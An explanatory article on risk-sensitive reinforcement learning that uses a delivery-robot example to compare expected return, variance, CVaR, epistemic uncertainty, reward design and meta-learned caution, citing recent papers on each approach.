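# Whether reinforcement learners need explicit risk or variance estimates to act safely under uncertainty

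## What the question asks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. The method has produced programs that play Go and backgammon, control robots and manage energy storage, and AI companies use it to train language models. In its standard form, the agent's only goal is to get the highest total reward on average.

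Two courses of action with the same average reward can differ greatly in how badly they may go wrong, and an agent steering a car may not get a second chance after a mistake. Some researchers conclude that a safe agent must also estimate how widely its results vary, how bad the worst of them are, or how little it knows about its environment. Others answer that an agent that maximizes average reward will be cautious enough if it learns from the right rewards under the right conditions.

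### The standard problem

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) builds it from a set of states, a set of actions, tables of transition probabilities and rewards, and a distribution over starting states. At each step the agent sees the current state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′) and gives the agent a reward r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

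The return is the total reward that the agent collects from a given moment on. Usually a discount factor γ (gamma), which is at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks the later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value, and a loss of 50 points fifty steps away counts for about a quarter of a point. The discount factor therefore already affects how much a distant disaster weighs, although engineers may choose it for other reasons, because it also governs how fast the algorithms converge, as Grand-Clément notes.

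Because the environment moves at random, the return is a random quantity, and the same policy can earn a high return on one day and a low one on the next. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected return, which is the average over all these possibilities. The value of a state, v(s), is the expected return from that state onwards. The Bellman equation ties the best achievable value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

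v(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

For each available action, the Bellman equation adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of each possible next state and averages these sums by their probabilities. The value of the present state is the highest of these averages. For finitely many states and actions, Grand-Clément proves that the equation has exactly one solution, and that an agent which always takes the action with the highest average does best from every starting state. Such an agent needs no memory of how it reached its current state, and it needs only one number per state, the mean return. A learning agent does not know the probabilities in advance, so it approximates the same means from the rewards it collects. Neither calculation requires the spread of the return.

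### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route or a long one and receives its whole reward at the end of the trip, so discounting has no effect. The short route gives a reward of +10 with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.05 the robot crashes and the reward is −50. The long route always gives a reward of +6.

The Bellman equation for the starting state compares the expected returns of the two routes. The short route gives 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 7 and the long route gives 6, so the agent takes the short route. This agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it chooses only by expected return. The possibility of a crash lowers the short route's value from 10 to 7, but the agent treats a 5% chance of losing 60 points as equivalent to a certain loss of 3.

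A designer who dislikes this can replace the mean with another risk measure, a rule that turns the whole distribution of returns into one number. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) describes the usual aim, in applications where certain outcomes must not happen, as giving more weight to large negative outcomes. The most common such measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average return over a chosen fraction of outcomes, counted from the worst. On the short route, the worst 10% of trips are the 5% that end in a crash and another 5% that arrive safely, so the CVaR is half of −50 plus half of 10, or −20. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) defines CVaR as an average over all levels of the lower tail, which allows a group of identical outcomes to be split in this way. The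 long route has no bad outcomes and a CVaR of 6, so an agent that maximises CVaR at the 10% level takes the long route.

Mild risk aversion is enough to reverse the choice. For any fraction λ above 5%, the short route's CVaR is 10 − 3/λ, which equals 7 when λ is 1 and falls below the long route's 6 when λ is less than 0.75. An agent that disregards only the luckiest quarter of its trips is therefore indifferent between the routes. Neither agent has miscalculated. The long route earns one point less per trip on average but removes a one-in-twenty chance of a crash, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the −50 stands for.

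### Why low variance is not safety

The oldest measure of risk is the variance, the average squared distance between the return and its mean. The short route's variance is 0.95 × (10 − 7)² + 0.05 × (−50 − 7)² = 171, and the long route's is zero. The long route is safer by both variance and CVaR, but low variance is not the same as safety. A route that always ends in the same fall off a cliff has zero variance and is still unsafe. A route that pays 6 on most days and occasionally much more has a higher variance, but only because some of its returns are unusually good.

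| Route | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 (95%) or −50 (5%) | 7 | 171 | −20 |
| Long | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Cliff | −50 | −50 | 0 | −50 |
| Windfall | 6 (95%) or 66 (5%) | 9 | 171 | 6 |

A disaster that is certain to happen has no variance, so an agent that minimised variance alone would have no reason to prefer the long route to going over the cliff. The windfall route has as much variance as the short one, but it never returns less than the long route.

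In practice, designers combine the variance with the mean, but the combined score can still rank options badly. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* lists a mean-variance criterion equal to half the variance minus the mean, where lower is better. The long route scores −6, the cliff scores 50 and the short route scores 78.5, so the criterion ranks the cliff, a certain crash, above the short route, which has a 5% chance of the same crash. Giving the variance a weight below one third would fix this case, but the variance grows with the square of the scale of the rewards, so measuring the same rewards in smaller units can bring the problem back.

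The general condition that fails here is monotonicity, which requires that if one return is at least as high as another in every outcome, its score is at least as high too. Grand-Clément includes monotonicity among the requirements for a "coherent" risk measure. The expectation and CVaR meet all of those requirements, but variance does not. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) nevertheless defends variance for manufacturing and process control, where engineers want to reduce the overall spread, such as differences between bolts, and CVaR would measure only the tail. The robot's owner has a different goal, and even CVaR captures it only as far as the reward does. If the −50 covers damage to the robot but not injuries to pedestrians, every number in the table omits those injuries too.

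### Chance and ignorance

So far the robot has known that the probability of a crash is 5%. Usually an agent has to estimate such figures, and the estimate may be wrong. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) separates two sources of uncertainty that a single probability does not distinguish. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, as in a coin toss, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's own ignorance. In the paper's example, someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail" as they are about the result of a coin toss, but they can resolve the first question by checking a dictionary. The paper also quotes the example of a weather forecaster who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, but might be very uncertain about a forecast of 20% because there is too little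 data.

The phrase "distributional uncertainty" can mean either the spread of outcomes within a distribution that the agent knows or doubt about which distribution holds. *R2L* (2025) uses "risk" for variability from both sources.

Suppose the robot thinks the short route is equally likely to be sound, with no crashes, or faulty, with a 10% chance of a crash on each trip. The chance of a crash on the next trip is again 5%, and the return still has a mean of 7, a variance of 171 and a CVaR of −20. For one forced choice, the return distribution is the same as in the original case. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often argue that if an agent must decide now, the source of its uncertainty may be irrelevant.

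Over a hundred trips on a route with a known 5% risk, good and bad trips offset each other, and the average will probably fall within a point or two of 7. On the doubtful route, the average will settle at 10 or at 4, depending on whether the route is sound. That was fixed before the first trip, so more trips won't bring the average closer to 7. If an inspection could reveal whether the route is sound, the robot could use the route when it is sound and go the long way when it is not, for an average of 8. The inspection is worth up to a point per trip, but it is worth nothing where 5% is already known to be the true rate.

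*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into the objective. The agent first computes the expected return under each possible set of transition probabilities, which averages out the chance. It then applies a risk measure to the results, so any aversion applies only to doubt about which set is correct. When the 5% is certain, the agent computes a single value for the short route, 7, and takes it. When the route may be sound or faulty, the agent computes 10 or 4, and if its risk measure is the worst case, it compares 4 with the long route's 6 and takes the long route. A risk-neutral agent would take the short route both times, and an agent that applies 10% CVaR to the return of a single trip would take the long route both times. Whether an agent should be averse to uncertainty therefore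 can't be answered without specifying which kind of uncertainty is meant.

Benyamine and colleagues also distinguish transition probabilities that are drawn at random once and then stay fixed from those that are redrawn at every step. If the road crew repaired or damaged the short route at random every night, the robot's uncertainty about the route would average out over its trips, much as ordinary randomness does.

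The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that "reducible", the usual mark of epistemic uncertainty, is a blurry notion. Extra measurements can make apparently random outcomes predictable. For example, the 5% might be due to patches of ice that a thermometer would reveal. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that researchers use the two terms inconsistently and for more concepts than two terms can distinguish.

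*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) argues against the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data removes. Its counterexample has two regions. All the training data come from the first, where every label is a fair coin toss. The label in the second region depends on a hidden fact that has no influence on the first. The learner remains completely uncertain about the second region however much data it gathers in the first, though a single observation from the second would remove that uncertainty.

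An agent meets the same difficulty under distribution shift, when the environment it acts in differs from the one it trained in. A million summer trips may give it no information about the road in January. The short route has the higher mean only while its crash probability is below one in fifteen. If winter raises that probability from 5% to 20%, the route's mean falls from 7 to −2, and the policy that was best in training becomes a bad one. This change doesn't affect the CVaR agent, because it already takes the long route. If winter flooded the long route instead, the agent would still take it, because in training that route had zero variance and a CVaR of 6.

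### Three meanings of "explicit"

An "explicit estimate" of risk can be any of three things, and much disagreement comes from people who have different ones in mind.

An explicit risk estimate can be a number that the agent computes while it runs. For example, a robot might calculate before setting off that the short route has a conditional value at risk (CVaR) of −20. An engineer can read that figure, log it or compare it with what happens later. But the robot can compute the CVaR of both routes and still ignore it, choosing the one with the higher average return.

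Risk or variance can be a term in the training objective. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* takes this approach, rewarding a high mean and penalising variance. Training must estimate the variance to penalise it, but the resulting policy may be a plain mapping from states to actions. A robot with such a policy takes the long route but has no variance estimate that someone could inspect to find out why.

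A risk estimate can also be information hidden inside the agent's neural network that affects its behaviour even though nobody designed the network to contain it. Suppose a robot trained only to maximise average reward, on both icy and dry mornings, learns to take a longer route when there is ice. Something in its network must differ between icy and dry mornings, because its behaviour does. The difference might be a general representation of danger that would also apply to floods and rockfalls, or just a narrow association between ice and one turning. We can't determine which by watching the robot only on icy mornings.

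A person who holds that agents need no explicit risk estimate may therefore mean that the network can do without a separate output for risk, or that the objective can do without a penalty, or that the agent needs no information about risk in any form. The last of these is hard to believe of an agent that must behave differently on dangerous roads and safe ones. The first two are live positions, and researchers have defended six views about them:

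- The right reward makes risk estimates unnecessary, because an agent that maximises the average will be as cautious as it should be once its designers have priced the disasters correctly.
- Agents can learn caution from varied training, since an agent that has met many kinds of road will go carefully wherever going carefully has paid.
- Risk belongs in the training objective, so that the agent maximises CVaR or some similar measure in place of the mean.
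- An agent should learn the whole return distribution, using a version of the Bellman equation that passes entire distributions from state to state.
- The missing estimate is of ignorance, and the agent should split the variance of its predictions into chance and ignorance and hold back where the ignorance is large.
- Safety should be a separate constraint, a limit on harm that the designers set and within which the agent is free to maximise reward.

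## The view that the right reward makes risk estimates unnecessary

The delivery robot takes the short route because its reward for a crash is only 60 points lower than its reward for a safe arrival. An owner who finds this reckless may have set the crash reward too high. If that reward is below −70, the short route's expected return drops below the long route's 6, and the same risk-neutral agent takes the long route. The agent still computes only averages, and its new caution comes entirely from the reward. Researchers who take this view want designers to express their dislike of disasters in the reward and leave the learning algorithm alone.

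Their best argument comes from decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed what follows if a person's preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B keeps that preference when the same chance of a third gamble C replaces part of each.
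- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

They proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when some utility function assigns each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A very cautious person and a reckless one can both satisfy the conditions, since each can maximise average utility with a different utility function.

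Continuity also offers a way to find the utilities. A designer can ask the robot's owner what crash risk would make the two routes equally good. If the answer is 2%, and a quick arrival stays at 10 and a slow one at 6, the crash reward x must satisfy 0.98 × 10 + 0.02x = 6, so x is −190. With this reward, the short route's expected return at a 5% crash risk is 0, and the robot goes the long way. If road repairs cut the risk to 1%, the expected return rises to 8 and the robot takes the short route, as its owner would want.

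The same reasoning explains risk aversion about money. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that most people would take a guaranteed $900,000 over a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth $1,000,000 on average. One reason is that $2,000,000 is less than twice as good as $900,000. A concave utility function, which rises more and more slowly with money, represents this preference, and maximising its average produces the cautious choice. Nauman and Cygan show that the deliberately pessimistic objectives in SAC and TD3, two existing learning algorithms for tasks with continuous actions, can also be read as maximising the average of a utility function, in this case an exponential one.

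### From one choice to a sequence

A reinforcement learner makes many choices and collects a reward after each one, so the argument needs a version for sequences of choices. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, supplied one with his reward hypothesis: maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal can represent everything people mean by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which preferences make the hypothesis true.

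They begin with preferences between histories, which are records of everything an agent observed and did, and between gambles over histories. If these preferences meet the four conditions, a suitable reward is easy to construct. The designer sets the reward for each step to the amount by which that step changed the utility of the agent's history, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But the right reward for a step can depend on everything that happened before it, while standard reinforcement learning uses a Markovian reward, which depends only on the latest step.

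To guarantee a Markovian reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Take a step t and two possible continuations, A and B. Putting t in front of both must multiply the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every A and B:

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

With a factor of 1, the earlier step makes no difference to how much the later ones matter. The Markov Reward Theorem is that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each step such that

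u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every history h, with a utility of zero for the empty history, and the preferred gamble is always the one with the higher expected utility. This is the familiar discounted return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that constructs the reward from the preferences, and they provide a version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean.

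The reward hypothesis therefore holds for some goals but not others, and it can easily fail when a goal includes aversion to risk. Suppose the robot's owner can afford one repair a day, and a second crash would close the business. The difference between a safe afternoon and a crash then matters far more after a morning crash than after a safe morning. To represent this, the morning crash would need a factor γ(t) above 1, which the theorem does not allow. A reward that scores each crash separately cannot represent the owner's goal.

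### What a reward for single steps cannot express

Skalse and Abate prove a general result of this kind. They ask whether a designer with a reward R₁ and return G₁ can write a second Markovian reward R₂ whose return is a concave function of G₁. A risk-neutral learner trained on R₂ would then be averse to risk in G₁.

Skalse and Abate's Theorem 2 rules this out for a fixed discount factor of at least 0.5. If two Markovian rewards rank all possible trajectories (endless sequences of states and actions) in the same order, then their returns satisfy G₁ = bG₂ + a for constants a and b, with b above zero. A designer who keeps that order can therefore change only the units and zero point of the return. The proof relies on the 0.5 limit, and Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem would hold without it. The limit excludes little in practice, since practitioners typically use a discount factor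 of 0.9 or more.

Economists usually model aversion to risk with exponential, quadratic or isoelastic utilities (powers of the return, or its logarithm). All of these rise with the return over the range where economists use them, so they rank trajectories in the same order as the return does. But they are curved, so by Theorem 2 no Markovian reward can reproduce them. With a concave utility, the tenth delivery of the day adds less than the first. A Markovian reward can't capture this because it must give the same reward for the same action in the same state.

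The theorem has two important limits, both of which Skalse and Abate discuss. First, it covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped problem, where each state has only one possible past, the final state identifies the whole history, so the designer can assign any utility to that history. The robot's single trip is such a problem, which is why a crash reward of −190 worked. Skalse and Abate reply that writing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed not to need, and that the reward would not produce the same behaviour in other environments.

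The second limit is that Skalse and Abate count a task as expressed only if the reward ranks all policies correctly. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy the best, a Markovian reward would suffice for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. It could give a reward of 1 for each action that the policy would take and 0 for every other action. But a designer who already knew the best policy would have little need for a learning agent. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because learning in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the others correctly.

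The exponential utility fails the test of Skalse and Abate but nearly passes that of Bowling and colleagues. Let the undiscounted total G be the first reward r plus the remainder G′, and let α be a positive number that sets the degree of aversion. Then

1 − e^(−αG) = [1 − e^(−αr)] + e^(−αr) × [1 − e^(−αG′)]

This has the same form as the equation in the Markov Reward Theorem, with a new reward of 1 − e^(−αr) and a discount of e^(−αr). Skalse and Abate exclude it because they use one discount for all steps. Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary between 0 and 1. That covers exponential utility if no reward is negative, but a loss would again need a discount above 1. In either case, an agent with an exponential utility can ignore its past gains and losses, because they scale the differences between all its future options by the same amount.

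This convenience depends on leaving the rewards undiscounted. Su, Hau and colleagues show in *Risk-averse Total-reward Reinforcement Learning* that for entropic risk, the risk measure built from an exponential utility, a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal when the agent maximises total undiscounted reward. They note that for some common discounted objectives, the best policy must depend on the history or at least on the time. Discounting shrinks the stakes of later gambles, so an agent with an exponential utility grows more willing to take them as time passes.

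### A choice that depends on earlier luck

Bowling and colleagues give a small example in which a penalty on variance makes the past matter. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, here with equal probability, and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its score is the mean of the total minus λ times the variance, where λ sets how strongly the designer dislikes variance. There are four ways to make the second choice without tossing a coin:

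| Second choice | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 − 0.25λ |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 − 0.25λ |
| Opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Same as the first reward | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 − λ |

Always choosing 1 is best when λ is below 2. Above 2, the agent does better to offset its first reward by taking 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, which requires knowing what the first reward was. If both first rewards lead to the same state, a policy that depends only on the state can't distinguish them, and choosing at random only adds variance. Bowling and colleagues conclude that no Markovian reward can lead a risk-neutral agent to the right policy here, because every Markovian reward has an optimal policy that ignores the past.

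They trace the failure to their fifth condition, but a variance penalty also violates independence. With λ at 3, a certain total of 1 scores 1, while an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.75. If each option then has a 50% chance of being replaced by a total of 3, the first scores −1 and the second about 0.19, so the preference reverses. No utility function of the total can represent such preferences.

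A defender of expected utility can answer that these preferences are not worth representing because they violate monotonicity. The even chance of 1 or 2 never yields less than the certain 1. But preferences that don't penalise variance can violate independence too. The robot that maximises CVaR at the 10% level strictly prefers the long route. If some other hazard gives both routes an additional 50% chance of a crash, the worst 10% of trips are all crashes on either route, so the robot becomes indifferent. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on expected harm can also violate independence.

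Many people also have preferences that violate independence. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, people often choose a certain million dollars over a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance of one million, which both options in the first choice include and neither option in the second does. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers the certain million to also prefer the 11% chance of one million. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that expected utility theory cannot capture certain attitudes to risk that many people have, and that it overlooks an important part of choosing good means to one's ends.

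If Buchak is right, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not show that all reasonable caution belongs in the utility function. Accepting the independence axiom still leaves open how an agent can maximise a concave utility over many steps. Both problems have a partial solution that does not change the learning algorithm.

### Adding the reward so far to the state

In the coin-toss example, the agent only needs to see its first reward. The single state before the second choice then becomes two, "has received 0" and "has received 1", and an ordinary policy can act differently in each. Combining the ordinary state with a running record of the reward so far gives an augmented state, which is a well-established idea. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions* (2023) explains that the step-by-step calculation behind most reinforcement learning algorithms cannot optimise CVaR directly. It cites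 a 2011 paper by Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott among those that solve the problem by adding the accumulated reward to the state.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, extend the method to a whole family of risk measures. The optimized certainty equivalent of a return G is

OCE(G) = max over b of { b + E[u(G − b)] }

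where E stands for the expectation and b is a number that one can think of as a target. The formula credits the agent with the target and then adds the expected utility of missing or exceeding it. The best target gives the value of the gamble. Different utilities produce different risk measures:

- u(x) = x gives the ordinary mean, whatever the target.
- u(x) = x − λx² gives the mean minus λ times the variance, and the best target is the mean itself.
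- u(x) = min(x/τ, 0) gives the CVaR over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. Exceeding the target earns nothing, and each point of shortfall costs 1/τ points.
- An exponential utility gives entropic risk.

The reduction turns any of these into an ordinary problem of maximising expected reward:

1. Choose a starting target, which Wang and colleagues call the initial budget, and make it part of the state.
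2. After each step, subtract the reward just received. The budget then shows how much the agent still has to earn to reach its target.
3. Pay the agent nothing until the last step. Then pay it u(r − b), where r is the last reward and b is the remaining budget. Because the budget has already absorbed the earlier rewards, this payment equals the utility of the total return minus the initial budget.
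4. Use an ordinary algorithm to find the policy with the highest expected payment.
5. Compare the initial budgets, and keep the one for which the budget plus the expected payment is greatest.

The method works because the two searches give the same result in either order. The designer wants the best policy, and the value of each policy depends on its best target. The designer can instead find the best policy for each target and then pick the best target. With the target fixed, the objective is an expected utility, which a risk-neutral learner can maximise.

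For CVaR at the 10% level, a route's value is the budget minus ten times the average shortfall. With a budget of 10, the short route falls short by 60 points in 5% of trips, an average of 3 points. Its value is therefore 10 − 30 = −20, the same CVaR as before, and no other budget gives a higher value. The long route does best with a budget of 6, which it always meets exactly.

| Initial budget | Short route | Long route | Agent's choice |
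|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25 | 0 | Long |
| 6 | −22 | 6 | Long |
| 10 | −20 | −30 | Short |

The last row shows why the choice of budget matters. An agent that starts with a budget of 10 takes the short route, because the long one is certain to fall 4 points below that. The overall maximum is 6, which comes from a budget of 6 and the long route. An agent that compares budgets properly therefore makes the choice that CVaR recommends, without sorting its trips from worst to best or calculating a variance.

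Tracking the budget adds little work. The budget changes by simple subtraction, so the agent doesn't have to learn how it behaves, and a designer can search for the initial budget on a fine grid of values. The amount of learning required is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the learner's total loss before it finds the best policy. For CVaR, this bound grows in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the fraction of worst outcomes being averaged. The bound is ten times as large for the worst 10% of outcomes as for the average over all outcomes, and a hundred times as large for the worst 1%.

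Wang and colleagues tested the method on a two-step problem designed so that every policy without memory would fail. The agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then chooses between a certain 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1.5 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. The goal is to maximize CVaR over the worst quarter of outcomes. Always gambling and always playing safe both give a CVaR of 0.5. The best policy gambles after a 0 and plays safe after a 1, which gives a total of 1.5 with probability 7/8 and 0 otherwise, for a CVaR of 0.75. The agent therefore takes more risk after bad luck, because only a win can keep its total out of the worst quarter.

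One version of their algorithm reached an average CVaR of 0.75 over ten runs, and another, based on gradual improvement of the policy, reached 0.71. With a variance penalty of 2, the two versions scored 0.81 and 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the best policy without memory. With entropic risk, the budget gave no advantage, as the algebra of the exponential utility predicts. Neural networks also learned the CVaR policy, but at about 2,000 training steps they tended to level off at a policy that ignored the budget, and they reached 0.75 only at about 8,000. Even in a problem with two decisions, a learner can take some time to learn to use its record of past reward. The experiment confirms that the reduction works as the theory predicts, but a designed problem this small doesn't show how well it would work in a car.

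In these results, an algorithm that only maximises expected reward learns to optimise a risk measure without estimating variance. This supports the view that the learning algorithm can stay as it is, but gives much weaker support to the stronger claim that the agent needs no information about risk. The agent must keep track of its reward so far, either in an added variable or in its own memory, and someone must have chosen the utility. The method also produces an explicit risk estimate as a by-product, because once the search is over, the best budget plus its expected payment is the CVaR of the chosen policy.

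### Raising the penalty instead

Instead of augmenting the state, designers often take the simpler approach of keeping the ordinary rewards and making the penalty for an accident larger than the actual harm. This can work well when a single accident ends the task, as it did with the crash reward of −190, but in other cases it is a poor substitute for a risk measure.

One problem is that a larger crash penalty changes how a crash compares with every other outcome. Suppose the long route is closed and the robot's only alternative to the short one is to drive into a canal, which is worse than a crash. The designer has raised the crash penalty from 50 to 190 but left the canal penalty at 60. If a storm increases the risk of a crash to 40%, the short route's expected return is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 190 = −70, and the robot chooses the canal. With the original rewards, both a risk-neutral agent and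 a CVaR agent would take the short route. The designer can fix this by raising the canal penalty too, but must then do the same for every bad outcome, which amounts to writing a utility function for the whole return.

Penalties for single events also miss losses that build up. A delivery robot may have a disastrous day because of twenty small delays, none of which would matter alone. Doubling the penalty for every delay makes the robot hurry equally on good and bad days, although the owner only minds delays that come on top of many others. Similarly, no fixed penalty for losing the second gamble could produce the best policy in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, because the agent should gamble after one of the two possible first rewards but not after the other.

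A penalty for crashes applies only when a crash happens, so near misses go unpenalized. An agent with accurate experience will still avoid dangerous positions, since crashes follow from them often enough to lower their value. But an agent trained in a simulator that understates the danger will value those positions too highly. Skalse and Abate suggest that an instruction to avoid states from which the agent could quickly reach an unsafe one might be more robust than an instruction to avoid only the unsafe states themselves. They prove that for any given environment, some ordinary reward expresses such an instruction, but that, except in trivial cases, no single reward expresses it in all environments. To write the reward, the designer has to know in advance which states are dangerous.

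The comparison between penalties and risk measures also partly supports the view that caution belongs in the reward. For a crash probability p of up to 10%, the short route's CVaR at the 10% level is 10 − 600p. A risk-neutral agent calculates the same value if the crash reward is −590. An engineer who chooses CVaR at 10% for this robot has therefore implicitly chosen a crash reward of −590, probably without calculating it, and the robot will avoid the short route whenever the risk exceeds one in 150. The owner, who would have accepted a risk of up to one in 50, valued the same crash at −190.

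## The view that caution can be learned from varied training

Even if a designer has set the right penalty for a crash, the robot still has to learn how likely a crash is, which varies from road to road. According to the second view, training can solve this problem. Researchers give the agent a memory and train it in many different environments, with return as the only objective. If enough unfamiliar roads are dangerous, agents that approach them carefully get higher returns on average. Training should then produce careful agents without a variance penalty or a separate estimate of what the agent doesn't know.

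### How training on averages can produce caution

Researchers call this method meta-learning, because the agent learns how to learn. For each training episode, the simulator picks an environment at random, and the agent cannot see which one it is in. The agent's memory, usually a recurrent neural network, starts each episode empty and records actions, observations and rewards. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the average return. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts to a new environment through its memory alone.

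Suppose the delivery robot makes two trips on each training road. Half the roads are sound, and the other half are faulty, with a 10% chance of a crash on each trip by the short route. With the original rewards, always taking the long route earns 12 over the two trips, and always taking the short one earns an average of 14. A robot that starts with the short route and switches to the long one after a crash averages 14.1. Crashes happen only on faulty roads, where the short route averages 4 per trip and the long route earns 6, so switching gains 2 points in the 5% of cases where the first trip ends in a crash. Training on average return therefore favours the robot that switches. It acts as if the crash had raised its probability of a faulty road from 50% to 100%, although nobody gave it that probability or asked it to compute one.

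*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) makes the general argument that the policy with the highest average return over many random environments is Bayes-optimal. That average estimates the expected return under a prior, which is the distribution from which the simulator draws environments. After any given history, each environment counts towards the average in proportion to its probability given that history, so the policy with the highest average always takes the action that is best under those updated probabilities. The agent's memory must keep whatever summary of the past this policy needs.

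The Tiger problem, a classic test, shows how maximising average return can produce caution. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other a treasure. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it opens the other. It can also listen first, which loses 1 point each time, but the sounds are sometimes misleading. If p is the probability that a door hides the tiger, opening it has an expected return of 10 − 110p, which is positive only when p is below 1/11, or about 9%. If sounds are right 80% of the time, one sound leaves a 20% chance of meeting the tiger, and two that agree leave about 6%. An agent that maximises its average return therefore listens at least twice before it opens a door.

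### What the agent's memory contains

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) compared trained networks with exact Bayes-optimal solutions on 14 small tasks. In ten tasks the network predicted the next observation, and in four it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents on every task, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

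Mikulik and colleagues also asked whether the networks performed the same calculation as a Bayes-optimal agent. For slot machines that either pay or don't, a Bayes-optimal agent needs only the number of wins and losses on each machine. They trained one network to translate the trained agent's memory into these counts and another to translate back. The first worked well, but the second was less reliable, probably because the memory holds more than the agent needs. For example, a Bayes-optimal predictor of coin flips is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, since only the counts matter, but a trained network may be in a different state after each.

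Decoding a belief from an agent's memory does not show that the agent uses it. In the slot-machine tasks, the memories of untrained networks also translated well into the optimal statistics. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network turns almost every history into a distinct state, from which a powerful enough translator can recover anything.

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, extended the comparison to harder tasks, including the Tiger problem. They compared agents that learned from reward alone with agents that also had a module that learned to predict the next observation and reward. The policy of the second kind acted on the module's summary of the past. Both kinds did nearly as well as possible on the easier tasks. When the tiger could move and the sounds were unreliable,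 only the agents with the predictive module came close to the optimum.

The reward-only agent also fell short in a task with eleven options. One of the first ten gave a reward of 5 and the rest gave 1. The eleventh gave 1 or less, but the size of its reward indicated which option was best. The agent learned to try the eleventh option first, but it did not use the information consistently. In principle, an agent can learn from reward alone to give up immediate reward for information, but in these experiments agents learned this more reliably when training also rewarded accurate prediction. The predictive module did not estimate variance or tail risk, so its success is not evidence that agents need such estimates.

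An agent can also earn high returns while its memory implies too much confidence. In *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, de Vries, He and colleagues (2025) fitted a probability distribution around the memory state of trained agents, based on how strongly small changes in that state affect the network. This distribution should narrow and settle as an agent gathers evidence. It narrowed, but successive distributions differed more and more, which de Vries and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. The plain recurrent agents still had the best returns in the comparison. This interpretation of overconfidence depends on the fitting method, since two alternatives gave distributions that hardly changed as evidence came in.

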